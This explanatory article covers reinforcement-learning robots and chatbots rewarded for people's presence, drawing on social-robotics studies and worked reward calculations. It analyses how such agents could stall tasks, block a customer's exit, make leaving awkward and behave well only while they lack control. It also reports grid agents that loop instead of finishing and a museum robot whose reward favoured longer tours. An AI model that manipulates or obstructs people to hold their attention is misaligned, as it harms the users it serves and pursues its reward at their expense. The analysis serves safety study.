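# Rewarding artificial agents for the presence of people, and the risk that they become attached

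## What it means to reward an agent for the presence of people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. The designer writes a rule that turns events into numbers, rather than specifying what the agent should do in each situation. Training then adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible. In some robots and some commercial software, the reward includes a presence reward, which rises whenever a person is near, visible or interacting with the machine.

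Designers often reward an agent for the presence of people for modest reasons, such as making a robot turn towards whoever is speaking. But any behaviour that keeps people nearby also raises the reward, whether or not they benefit, and training can strengthen such behaviour as readily as it strengthens good service. If some people bring more reward than others, the agent may also learn to favour them. The direct evidence on how far this happens in practice comes from small robots, simulations and chatbots.

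### A household robot as a learner

Suppose a robot tidies a flat for one resident. At each step it has a description of its situation, called the state, with details such as which room it is in, its battery level, whether a cup is on the floor, and whether the resident is in view. The robot then takes an action, such as driving to the kitchen or staying put. The state changes, and the robot receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and it learns by changing that policy.

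A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, because driving to the kitchen earns nothing until the robot gets there. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, give the standard way of adding up rewards over time. The sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after r₁ keeps about 35 per cent of its value. With γ = 0, the robot would act only for the next reward.

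The value of a state is the return that the agent expects from it under its policy. Many algorithms also estimate a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). The method that Akalin and Loutfi find most often in social robotics, Q-learning, corrects this estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the best value available in the next state, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Because each state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it, value spreads backwards. If the agent is rewarded for sitting beside the resident, the doorway to the living room becomes valuable too, and then the hall leading to it.

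### The presence reward

The presence reward enters as one extra term:

r = r_task + β·h

The robot earns r_task for tidying. The presence detector (a sensor and its software) sets h to 1 when it registers a person and to 0 otherwise. The weight β sets how much reward a step with a person detected earns relative to a step of tidying.

Suppose the robot is beside the resident, who will read in the living room all evening. A cup on the kitchen floor is worth 5 points. The robot needs ten steps to reach and clear it, and ten more to return. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Staying yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or about 10. The trip yields about 3.15 after discounting: 1.94 for the cup and 1.22 for the company that resumes on the twenty-first step. The robot therefore stays. With β at 0.1, staying yields 1 and the trip about 2.06, so the robot goes. None of these totals depends on whether the resident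 wanted company or a clean kitchen.

A recent robot shows how close working systems come to this formula. Vu and Liu (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a wheeled robot to accompany a walking person. Its reward has three parts:

- Whenever the person is within a set distance (D = 0.75), the robot earns 50. Beyond that distance it earns reward for closing the gap and loses reward for letting it widen.
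- Abrupt changes of position around the person cost a little.
- Coming too close to an obstacle costs 200, which the designers set high so that safety would override everything else.

In the notation above, β is 50, and h is 1 inside the circle. The robot succeeded in 86 per cent of 50 simulated trials, against 62 per cent for an earlier reinforcement learning method. A trial failed if the robot collided with something or stayed more than two metres from the person for over five seconds, so staying near the person was part of the test of success as well as the reward.

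That is reasonable for a machine whose only job is to walk with someone, and two features of the design limit what the reward can do. The policy only chooses among up to 64 points on an ellipse around the person, so it can't choose to stop accompanying them. A separate controller keeps the robot out of the person's intimate space. The household robot has neither restriction, and it can choose between company and its other work.

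The weight on presence can also be negative. *SINRL* (2025), a method for robots that navigate among people, uses an earlier reward by Flögel and colleagues in which each person within a certain radius can only lower the score. The robot loses reward for moving at a different speed from the person and for entering their personal space. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot bartender by Keizer and colleagues that received a reward of 350 for a completed order and a penalty of 1 while a customer was dealing with it but had not yet got a drink. Engineers choose whether nearby people raise or lower an agent's reward, and they have built agents of both kinds.

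### Presence, feedback and welfare

Rewards can depend on people in other ways that are easy to mistake for a reward for presence. Many robots learn from feedback, in which a person judges what the robot has done. Akalin and Loutfi report an experiment by Barraquand and Crowley in which people trained Sony's robot dog Aibo by caressing it for good behaviour and tapping it for bad. Feedback may also be implicit, as when a joke-telling robot is rewarded for laughter and smiles. In both cases the reward depends on how the person responds to an action. A person who sits in the room and ignores the robot gives it no feedback but still sets h to 1.

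A reward for welfare would depend on how well things are going for the person. Some robots in the survey approximate this. Mitsunaga and colleagues had a robot adjust its distance, gaze and speed to reduce signs of discomfort, which they read from how much people shifted their bodies and how long they looked at the robot. Chan and colleagues used a heart-rate sensor and the state of a memory game to judge whether a player was stressed, and counted their robot's actions as successful when the player became less stressed. These measurements are proxies, meaning they stand in for what the designer wants. Calmness during a game is a limited measure of how well someone's life is going, though a closer one than their presence alone.

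The household robot example shows how rewarding presence differs from rewarding feedback or welfare. When the resident sleeps on the sofa, the robot still receives the presence reward but gets no feedback, and the resident's welfare probably depends on the robot keeping quiet. When the resident goes out to dinner with friends, the presence reward falls to zero, though this may be the resident's best evening of the week. When the resident shouts at the robot for blocking the front door, the feedback is negative, but the presence reward continues because the resident is still there.

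In practice, rewards for presence are hard to separate from rewards given as feedback. A person has to be there to give feedback, and Akalin and Loutfi note that human teachers tend to give more praise than punishment. If feedback is positive on average, states with a person in them acquire positive value, and an agent trained on feedback alone may come to favour company. This is an inference from how value spreads between states, and no experiment in their survey tests it. Human teachers also give less feedback as training goes on, which would weaken the effect. Rewards for engagement, which are common in robot tutors, are even harder to classify. They are usually computed from faces and movement, and they rise both when a child finds the lesson worthwhile and when the robot is merely hard to ignore.

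### What counts as attachment

The word "attachment" comes from the study of infants. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, described a control system rather like a thermostat. It monitors whether a protective figure is accessible, and when accessibility drops below a set point, the child cries, follows or clings until the figure is close enough again. *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), by Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who built on his work, defines attachment behaviour as behaviour that predictably keeps an individual near one or a few significant others. An attachment is a lasting tie to a partner whom no one else can fully replace, and unexplained separation causes distress. In an attachment, unlike other affectional bonds, the individual looks to the partner for security and can set out from that secure base to explore.

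In her account of how the tie develops, a newborn's crying brings a caregiver near but is aimed at no one in particular. The baby gradually learns to tell people apart and directs its signals at some more than others. Around the middle of the first year, it can move towards people on its own and begins to grasp that the caregiver exists even when out of sight. Separation distress appears only then. A robot with the plain formula above is at the newborn's stage, since h is 1 for anybody. To become attached to someone, it would also need a state that distinguishes one person from another and a way to represent a person who has left. The formula also lacks Bowlby's set point, so it gives as much reward for the thousandth hour of company as for the first.

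Robot researchers have often used the word "attachment" loosely. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, propose four questions about any tie between a person and a robot. Is there a tie, shown by persistence, emotional significance, voluntary closeness and distress at separation? Is it selective? Does the robot regulate the person's bodily state, for example by reducing stress? Does the person seek the robot out under threat and use it as a base from which to explore? Calling the tie an attachment requires a yes to every question except the third.

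By Khan and Blagrove's standard, a test of selectivity should offer a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit, so that only the shared history differs. Time spent together is not enough to establish selectivity, because the figure an infant singles out is not reliably the one who does most of the routine care. When they applied the procedure to a sample of published work, they found one study that explicitly established selectivity. Several studies with "bonding" in the title had not shown that there was any relationship to classify.

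Whether people become attached to machines, the matter for which Khan and Blagrove built their procedure, is a different question from whether a machine becomes attached to people. They expressly leave the latter aside, but the behavioural part of their criteria carries over. For an artificial agent, attachment can mean a pattern of four things that an observer could record:

- **Seeking closeness.** The agent approaches a person, or stays with them, when no task requires it.
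- **Preferring particular people.** It chooses one person over another who is just as near, just as easy to detect and just as rewarding at that moment, so that only past dealings can explain the choice.
- **Resisting separation.** It acts to delay, prevent or undo the person's departure.
- **Persistence.** The pattern is still there after weeks, or after the reward that produced it has changed.

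These four conditions leave out emotional significance, which Khan and Blagrove take from people's self-reports, and they do not show whether the agent has feelings. They are also weaker than Khan and Blagrove's standard because they do not require the agent to use the person as a refuge or a secure base. An agent that met all four would have at most what Khan and Blagrove call an affiliative preference. But the conditions describe the behaviours that would matter to the person. A robot that follows everyone meets only the first condition, and calling it attached would repeat the mistake that Khan and Blagrove find in the literature on human users.

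### Why designers want such a reward

The most common motive is practical. A robot that is supposed to help people must first notice them, and rewards for finished tasks come too rarely for it to learn this quickly. Akalin and Loutfi describe several remedies in their survey, which covers only physical robots that interacted with real people, mostly in controlled laboratories. Lathuilière and colleagues rewarded a robot for the number of faces in its camera's view, with a bonus when those faces included the people speaking. The robot Maggie had internal drives, including a social one, that worked much like Bowlby's thermostat. Its reward was the change in its overall "well-being", a score that fell as the drives went unmet, so a drive that was already satisfied could earn it no further reward.

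A robot can learn to be attentive without being rewarded for people's presence, though. Qureshi and colleagues first gave a Pepper robot 1 point for each successful handshake and took away 0.1 for each failure, so it could earn points only with a person in front of it. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) describes their later system, which instead rewarded the robot when a second network correctly predicted whether eye contact, a smile or a handshake would follow the robot's action. An empty corridor is easy to predict, so this reward does not necessarily fall when people leave. The robot learned to look at people who were mildly engaged, to wave at distant people who were not looking, and to wait when people were busy, absent or walking away.

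Other designers have scientific or commercial aims. Some researchers build attachment into an agent to model how it works in infants, and the agent learns partly from how near its caregiver is. Companies want products that people keep using, and a chatbot trained to hold its users' attention has something close to a presence reward.

Attachment theory gives some reason for caution about the hope that an AI which finds people rewarding will come to care for them. The theory treats seeking security from someone and looking after them as separate behavioural systems. Ainsworth reports that researchers hesitate to call a mother's bond to her infant an attachment, since a mother does not normally base her own security on her child. A presence reward resembles the infant's side of that relationship, because the learner gains from having the other person near. A strong wish to keep someone close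 also does not guarantee good care. Ainsworth cites work by Crittenden on mothers who maltreat their children yet desperately want to keep them from being taken into foster homes.

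## How a person's presence is turned into a reward

In the household robot's reward, h stands for whether a person is present, but no sensor measures this directly. A robot has camera images, sound and perhaps pressure on its hand, and its designers decide which pattern in those signals counts as a person. Training then raises the number that the software computes, whether or not a person is actually there.

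### A robot head that learns where to look

Lathuilière, Massé and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Based Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Gaze Control in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a robot whose whole job is to look at people. They used Nao, a small humanoid with a camera and four microphones in its head. About every 0.3 seconds the robot either keeps its head still or turns it one fixed step left, right, up or down. A sideways step covers about 9 degrees. The reward for each step comes about as follows:

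1. Software searches the camera image for 18 kinds of body landmark, such as noses, ears, elbows and knees, and marks where each appears on a grid of 7 by 5 cells.
2. The software counts the faces in view, F. It needs a nose, eyes or ears to count a face, so a person whose legs alone are in the picture adds nothing.
3. The microphones pick up the direction of any speech, including speech from outside the picture. If the speech comes from within the camera's view, a second number, Σ, is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
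4. The robot receives R = F + αΣ, with F and Σ measured after the head has moved.

Here α is the weight on speech, not the learning rate in Q-learning. With α = 0, only faces count. With α = 1, a speaker in view adds as much reward as one more face, so the robot receives a reward of 2 for either two silent people or one person talking. This design has no r_task, so presence is the entire reward.

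The robot learns by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a neural network that estimates the value of each head movement. The network is recurrent, which means that it carries information forward from earlier inputs, in this case the last five observations. This helps because a person who leaves the frame also disappears from the current input. In simulation the average reward was 0.26 per step with only the current observation and 0.43 with five. Attachment would require a way to represent someone who has gone, and this short memory is a small beginning. But five observations cover little more than a second, and the input doesn't identify individuals.

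Body landmarks that don't add to the reward still help the robot decide where to turn. If the camera shows a pair of legs, there is probably a face above them, so turning upward is likely to lead to a reward. Lathuilière and colleagues found that, in simulation, the robot earned clearly more reward with whole-body landmarks than with faces alone.

The discount factor limits how far the robot will go for a larger group. Looking steadily at one face is worth about 10. Three faces elsewhere would be worth 30 on arrival, but each step without a face takes a tenth off what remains. Moving is therefore worthwhile only if the search takes at most ten steps, or about three seconds of turning. The robot also needs some sign that the group is there, such as voices.

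### Training on simulated people

The network needed about 150,000 steps to learn, which on the real robot would take more than 12 hours of people walking about in front of it. Lathuilière and colleagues therefore trained it in a simulator, which took about 45 minutes. The simulator modelled one or two people moving in an area larger than the robot's head could cover, and directly supplied the landmark positions and speech directions that the software would otherwise have extracted from pictures and sound.

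Its people did not move until the robot had had them in view. Once seen, a person moved at each step with a probability of 95 per cent while in view, 85 per cent when just outside the picture, and 25 per cent when far from where the robot was looking. The designers wanted to make waiting useless. If people wandered everywhere, a motionless head would collect reward whenever somebody happened to pass, and the robot might learn to stay still. Because unseen people didn't move, the robot had to search for its first face, and because visible people nearly always moved, it had to follow them to keep earning reward.

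They also trained and tested networks on recorded video of conversations, using a small window moving across a wide picture in place of the robot's camera. Each episode began with no face in the window. They compared four kinds of network, and the table gives the average reward per step for three of them. Late fusion means the network processes sound and images separately before combining them.

| Input to the network | Video, faces only | Video, with speaker bonus | Simulator, faces only | Simulator, with speaker bonus |
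|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and images (late fusion) | 1.83 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Images alone | 1.85 | 2.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Sound alone | 1.47 | 1.82 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

A score of 1.83 means the robot's window held nearly two faces on average, in recordings with about four people. On video, sound did not increase the number of faces in the window, and it helped only a little when speakers earned a bonus. It helped more in the simulator, where people were fewer and harder to find.

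The video scores are inflated for every method because the people in the recordings mostly sat near the middle of the picture. One hand-written rule followed a face when one was available and otherwise moved the window towards the centre. It scored 1.62 on video but only 0.14 in the simulator, the worst result of any method there.

This also helps explain why, on the real robot Nao, the policy trained on video failed in preliminary trials while the one trained in the simulator worked without further training. Lathuilière and colleagues attribute the failure to the central position of the faces in the videos, the use of only two rooms, participants who hardly moved and the absence of motor noise. With the simulator-trained policy, the robot searched until it found someone, and followed that person if they moved. If they stood still, it kept them in the frame while looking nearby for others,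 and when more people appeared, it shifted to fit in as many as it could. It lost people who moved quickly. The evidence for all this is filmed demonstrations, with no scores from the live sessions. Still, the comparison suggests that a crude simulator that punishes inactivity can train a robot to find people better than real footage in which they are always in the same place.

### Other signals and what they teach

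A robot rewarded for the number of faces it sees explores until it finds a person and then follows that person. A more natural habit would be to check now and then on everyone it has seen. To encourage this in a simulated version of the gaze task, Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022), in *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, gave the robot a reward of 2 − e^(−t) for each visible face, where t is the time since that person was last in view.

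Under this rule, the robot receives a reward of about 1 per step for someone who stays in view, 1.63 when someone returns after one unit of time, and nearly 2 when they return after a long absence. It can't gain by looking away from a lone person, because it loses about 1 for every step without them and their return adds less than 1. With people on both sides of a room, however, glancing between them can earn more than staring at one, unless turning takes too long or a separate penalty for head movement cancels the gain. The rule also requires a separate timer for each person. A simulator can supply each person's identity, but a real robot would have to recognise individuals, as it would to become attached to one of them.

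In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) rewarded a Pepper robot for touch, using a sensor under a woollen glove on its hand. The robot greeted people in cafeterias, common rooms and a reception area for about four hours a day over 14 days. Only handshakes could earn a reward. Waiting, looking and waving earned 0, but the robot learned to use all three because a look or a wave could come before a handshake. It waited when someone was working on a laptop or had their hands full. Volunteers who judged its choices in new scenes put its accuracy at 95.3 per cent. That is a better test than the reward, which depended only on handshakes, because the volunteers were asked what was appropriate.

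With no penalty for a failed handshake, the robot always tried to shake hands, but with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to try at all. If only the next reward counts, an attempt with a chance of success p and a penalty c earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 9 per cent for a penalty of 0.1, the one volunteers liked best of the five that Qureshi and colleagues tried.

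In later trials reported in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, a robot acting at random succeeded in 17 per cent of its attempts to shake hands, and the robot trained on the handshake reward succeeded in 48 per cent. With a penalty of 0.1 for each failure, even the random attempts would have earned a small net reward. A reward can therefore favour bothering people who mostly don't respond, as long as the penalty for each refusal is small.

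Penalties for coming too close can teach a robot to stop at a distance. *Learning Proxemic Behavior Using Reinforcement Learning with Cognitive Agents* (Millán-Arias, Fernandes and Cruz, 2021) simulates an agent that moves on a grid towards a stationary figure. The agent loses 0.8 for entering the uncomfortable zone of squares around the figure and 1 for reaching the figure. It gains 1 for sending a signal from the ring of squares just outside the zone, and it learned to go there and signal. Unlike a presence reward, this scheme gives the agent no reason to linger, because a correct signal ends the episode and the agent loses 0.1 for most other steps.

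A reward term meant to protect personal space can also end up rewarding a robot for staying far from people. For a robot that drives through a simulated crowd, Ballou and colleagues used d/d_s − 1, where d is the distance to the nearest person and d_s is the distance at which that person's comfort zone ends. The term is negative inside the zone, as intended, but it keeps rising with distance outside it, so the robot earns 2 at three times the comfort distance. On its own, the term would send the robot to the emptiest corner of the room. In their simulation, it is one part of a weighted sum that also rewards reaching a destination.

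Some robots earn reward for a user's engagement. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) points out that engagement is an outward state, often labelled by observers, and that a user who keeps eye contact may count as highly engaged while feeling uncomfortable or frustrated. Gaze can also understate a user's engagement. According to *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), gaze becomes less reliable when people are busy with another task. The same paper reports that some robots that adapted their behaviour to engagement failed to raise it or annoyed their users.

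Recent work on robots that follow people still relies on plain nearness. Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025), in *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, trained an agent on a small grid to follow a person to a destination the agent did not know. The agent earned reward at every step for perceiving the person and staying near, lost reward for collisions, and received a large final reward when the person arrived. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) scores simulated robots partly by the share of steps they spend one to two metres from a person and facing them. Unlike a count of faces, this kind of score sets a minimum and maximum distance, but it still rises with every step the robot spends with a person.

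### When the detector is wrong

All of these rewards depend on detections, so anything that sets off the detector produces a reward. None of these experiments tested what this means for the gaze robot, so the following is analysis. A framed portrait that the landmark software detects as a person would add 1 to F at every step. A television showing a newsreader could trigger the speaker bonus as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, a portrait that registers at every step gives a total discounted reward of 10, while a person whose face registers half the time gives about 5. A robot that learned in a room with both could come to prefer the portrait, because the portrait stays in place and always faces the room.

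How much harm this does depends on when the robot learns. Nao's policy was trained in the simulator before use, so a portrait could draw the robot's gaze but could not change the policy. The paper describes simulated errors such as missed faces and false sounds, but does not mention false faces. Lathuilière and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that a robot can keep training while in use, without outside sensors or a person to supply the reward. But then nobody would be there to correct the reward, and the robot could learn from every false detection.

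The Pepper robot did learn from its real sensor, a glove that registered pressure. According to the description of the handshake, the robot responds to a touch by grabbing "an object (hopefully the person's hand)", so a bag pushed against the glove would have earned the same reward as a greeting. The version of Pepper that earned reward for predicting people's reactions relied on software to label smiles and eye contact. A step was labelled as a smile if the software detected one in any of eight successive images, so a single false detection could mislabel the whole step. The prediction network got all its labels right in 88.9 per cent of test cases, but the same software had supplied the answers it was tested against, so the figure doesn't show how often people really smiled.

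Missed detections cause a different problem. The gaze robot gets no reward for someone who sits with their back to the camera or moves too quickly for it to follow. If the software detects one resident's face less reliably than another's, perhaps because of where they usually sit, the robot gets less reward from that resident and may learn to look elsewhere. An observer could mistake this for attachment to the other resident.

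### Actions that change where people are

Nao can only turn its head, which mostly changes what the camera sees rather than where people are, so the simplest way to get more reward is to look in the right direction. But a robot's gaze also affects who speaks next in a conversation, as Lathuilière and colleagues note, so a glance might bring about the speech that earns the bonus. In their simulator, people also began to move once the robot had looked at them. Only in the recorded video was the robot unable to affect anyone.

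An agent with more actions has more ways to raise the same reward. It can move to where people are, or it can act so that they come or stay. The reward is the same either way. Pepper's wave is a mild example of the second. In one sequence that Qureshi and colleagues illustrate, two people come into view, the robot looks at them and waves, and a handshake follows. One sequence can't show that the wave caused the handshake, but if waving often led to handshakes, training would strengthen it.

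Robots that move their whole bodies can also get in the way. The follower built by Alcedo and colleagues earns reward for each step near the person, so in principle it could earn more from a longer walk. Only the large final reward gives it a reason to let the person arrive. Nothing in their results suggests that it obstructed anyone. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to find a person in a simulated home and follow at a safe distance, and it learned to give way when it was blocking the person's path. A follower has a reason to back out of a doorway if it must keep its distance, but not if it is rewarded only for being close.

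In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a Pepper robot in simulation to join a conversation between two people, who shifted their positions as it approached. One part of the reward, whose weight they call egoism, encouraged the robot to join the group. Another, whose weight they call altruism, penalised it for making the others move. Twelve participants then tried the trained robot in person and rated its approach as more polite and less rude than that of a robot steered by a standard model of social forces. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because only one of the robots had learned its behaviour.

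## Why an agent rewarded for presence tries to keep people there

Most of the robots described so far look for people or accompany them, but a robot that does jobs for people has a conflict built into its reward. People usually leave once their job is done, which ends the presence reward. Whether the best policy is to finish the job or prolong it depends on a few numbers the designers choose and on whether the robot can influence when people leave.

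### When stalling pays more than finishing

Suppose a robot in a hardware shop helps a customer find a part. The robot earns a reward of 10 for handing over the part, then the customer leaves and it earns nothing more. At any step before that, the robot can stall, for example by searching the wrong shelf. It earns the presence reward β for each step it stalls because the customer is still there.

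If the customer waits for as long as the robot stalls, the return from stalling for ever is

β + γβ + γ²β + … = β/(1 − γ)

Stalling beats finishing when the bonus β exceeds 10(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the bonus has to be above 1, but with γ = 0.99 it only has to be above 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for finishing the job. A more far-sighted agent will therefore stall for a smaller bonus, because it gives more weight to the future company that finishing would end.

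If the agent stalls for a while and then finishes, its return is a weighted average of the return from finishing at once, 10, and the return from never finishing, β/(1 − γ), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. As β passes the threshold, the best policy therefore switches directly from finishing at once to never finishing, and a designer who raised β in small steps might get no warning.

Real customers give up. Let a stalled customer leave with probability q = 0.2 after each step, and let β be 3 and γ be 0.9. The value of stalling, V, is then the bonus for this step plus the discounted value of carrying on, which counts only if the customer stays:

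V = 3 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, so V = 3/0.28 ≈ 10.7

That is slightly more than 10, so the robot still stalls, although the average customer now walks out after five steps without the part.

If the robot can also park in the doorway, and this stops the customer from leaving, stalling is worth 3/0.1 = 30. That is 19.3 more than without blocking, so the robot would accept a one-off penalty of up to that amount, nearly twice the reward for the job, to block the exit. An action that only halved the chance of leaving, to 0.1, would raise the value of stalling to 15.8, and the robot would accept a penalty of up to 5.1 to take it. A shop robot might do this by saying that the part must be on the next shelf, and a chatbot by writing a reply that makes it awkward to say goodbye.

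| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus above which stalling wins, if the customer never leaves | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus above which stalling wins, if the customer leaves with q = 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.08 |
| Value of stalling at β = 3, exit open | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Value of stalling at β = 3, exit blocked | 30 | 300 |
| Most the robot would pay to block the exit | 19.3 | 285.6 |

When customers are free to leave, far-sightedness makes only a modest difference to stalling. Even with γ close to 1, stalling is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 10q, which is 2 here, because customers soon leave and the agent can't collect the bonus for long. When the exit is blocked, this minimum disappears, and the value of blocking rises steeply with γ.

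At γ = 0.9, a bonus between 1 and 2.8 is the most deceptive. With β = 2, stalling an unhindered customer is worth only 7.1, so the robot hands over the part at once and looks entirely helpful. But stalling a customer who can't leave is worth 20, so if the same robot gained a way to hold the door, it would give up as much as 10 in reward to use it. Good behaviour in a shop where the robot has no influence over the door is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a shop where it does.

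### What the calculation assumes

The sums describe the best policy for this reward, which training doesn't always find. A robot that never tries standing in the doorway won't learn how much reward that brings. The example also assumes that the robot can finish whenever it chooses, that annoying the customer doesn't reduce its reward, and that nobody else comes in.

That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that each time the robot finishes a job, a new customer brings another ten steps later. Prompt service is then worth 15.4 at γ = 0.9, and stalling is worth more only if β exceeds about 1.5. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 1.05, up from 0.1 under the original assumption. In a busy shop, a far-sighted robot has a good reason to finish, because stalling one customer keeps it from serving the next. The danger is greatest where jobs are rare or where the robot serves one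 person, as many companion robots do.

The result also depends on the robot being able to affect when the customer leaves. It does this by choosing when to hand over the part, because she leaves once she has it. If she instead left when her bus came, with or without the part, the robot would collect the same presence reward either way, and finishing would add 10. It would therefore finish immediately, however large β is.

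Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this point in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. In the shop, the chain runs from the robot's policy to the customer's departure and then to the later presence reward. If the bus timetable determines when the customer leaves, there is no arrow from the policy to the departure, so the robot has no incentive to control it.

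Everitt and colleagues distinguish this incentive from the value of control, which is how much more an agent could earn if it could set a variable itself. The 19.3 is a value of control, and it exists even while the robot cannot block anything. A new arm or a remote lock on the door would turn it into an incentive. The diagrams show only whether an incentive is possible, and measuring its strength requires numbers like those in the table.

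### Agents that never finish

Experiments with simulated agents confirm that a steady positive reward can stop an agent from finishing its task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, trained agents on five small grid tasks, such as reaching a square or opening a red door. An episode ended when the agent completed the task or made certain mistakes. The agents learned by imitating an expert. A second network scored how closely each step resembled the expert's, and a formula converted that score into a reward.

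When the formula gave only positive rewards, the agents completed the simplest task in 3 per cent of test runs and never completed the other four. When they received the same positive reward at every step, whatever they did, they never completed any of the five tasks. Under positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit. When the formula gave only negative rewards, success rates were between 83 and 100 per cent.

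Jena and colleagues also calculate when looping is worth at least as much as finishing in an idealised case. An agent one step from the end can finish and receive one more reward R, or it can alternate for ever between a wrong move that earns nothing and a right move that earns R. Looping is worth γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This is at least R once γ reaches 0.618, and practical discount factors are nearly always higher. The threshold is so low because finishing earns no prize beyond R, whereas the shop robot gets 10. The experiments therefore support the direction of the argument, but they involved no people and didn't test how large a prize would outweigh the bonus.

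Penalizing a robot for time spent with people can also fail, because an agent penalized at every step can gain by ending the episode early, whether or not it has done the job. In one task, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed. With a constant penalty per step, the agent's success rate was zero. A shop robot with such a reward might gain by sending customers away without their parts.

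### A museum guide that learned to give longer tours

The closest real-world test comes from Lindsey, a wheeled robot that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, UK. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) wanted to stop visitors leaving tours early. Over an earlier 103-day period, visitors had completed only about 18 per cent of the more than 2,300 tours the robot began. Under its original policy, the robot showed the exhibits in a fixed order and asked visitors at each one whether they wanted to hear more. The learning version chose the order and decided for itself whether to give the longer description.

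The robot's reward came from a network that scores engagement from video. *Are you still with me?* (Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide, 2020) describes the network, which takes about a second of film from the robot's camera and gives everyone in view, together, a single score from 0 to 1. To provide training data, three people turned a dial to rate engagement as they watched recordings of tours, 5 hours and 50 minutes in all. Their ratings agreed moderately to strongly, with average correlations from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on how much the ratings were smoothed over time. On new recordings, the network's mean squared error was 0.126, which means its scores were typically off by about 0.35 on the 0-to-1 scale.

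The score measures more than presence. On film from a different robot, the network distinguished well between moments when people were interacting with the robot and moments when they weren't. Del Duchetto and colleagues also show three frames of people who were near that robot without engaging with it, and correctly note that they scored lower than engaged people. But those frames still scored 0.58, 0.53 and 0.19, so a robot could earn more than half the maximum from someone just standing nearby.

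Lindsey's software averaged the score over each action, such as walking to an exhibit or describing it, and sorted the average into low, medium or high. It then picked the reward at random from the matching third of the scale, so the reward averaged 1/6 for a low action, 1/2 for a medium one and 5/6 for a high one. No action could earn a negative reward. Del Duchetto and Hanheide remark that this has an "implicit effect of favouring longer tours".

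The robot earns 1/6 for each step with a bored group and 5/6 for each step with an absorbed one, so five bored steps earn as much as one absorbed step. This is true wherever the steps fall in a tour, because the learning algorithm adds up the rewards without discounting later ones. The robot's rules allow at most 17 actions in a tour of five exhibits, counting the introduction, the ending and all the longer descriptions. A group that is bored throughout a 17-action tour earns the robot about 2.8, more than the 2.5 it earns from a group that listens with full attention to the introduction and the first exhibit and then leaves satisfied.

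The robot learned during eight weeks from December 2021, after a long closure for the pandemic. It then went back to its original policy for two weeks as a check. During the learning period:

- Visitors saw 22.8 per cent more exhibits per tour than before.
- The rate of completed tours rose by more than 30 per cent.
- Measured engagement was lower than in the earlier period.

In the two check weeks, tour length and completion fell back to about their old levels, so the museum's reopening is unlikely to be the only reason tours had become longer. Measured engagement rose again.

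Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made it harder for the network to recognise engagement. Masks could plausibly explain a drop compared with 2019, but they explain the recovery in the check weeks only if fewer visitors wore them then, and the researchers report no count. Alternatively, people who would previously have left may have stayed and lowered the average, without anyone becoming more bored. Or the robot may have made tours longer at the expense of visitors' interest, which its reward permitted. The published averages can't separate these explanations, and nobody asked the visitors whether they preferred the longer tours.

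Under the old policy, the robot stopped at each exhibit to ask whether the visitor wanted more, which gave the visitor a natural moment to leave. The new policy also removed this question, and some of the gain may have come from that. The check weeks can't show whether it did, because they restored the question and the fixed order at the same time.

Some of what the robot learned looks like good guiding. It gave longer descriptions more often early in the tour, and later gave them mostly when engagement was medium or high. An agent trying only to prolong the tour would have given them regardless of engagement. Under the original policy, low engagement at the first stop was associated with a 20 per cent lower chance of continuing, so the reward gave the robot some reason to interest people as well as to talk longer.

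Lindsey also had few ways to stall. Visitors could walk away at any moment, and none of the robot's actions obstructed them. Tours ended after five or six exhibits, and the robot couldn't show the same exhibit twice. It had tried only about 13 per cent of the possible combinations of situation and action. The robot lowered the rate at which people left by changing what it offered them, but the study didn't test the same reward in a robot with no limit on the length of its tours.

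### Means treated as ends

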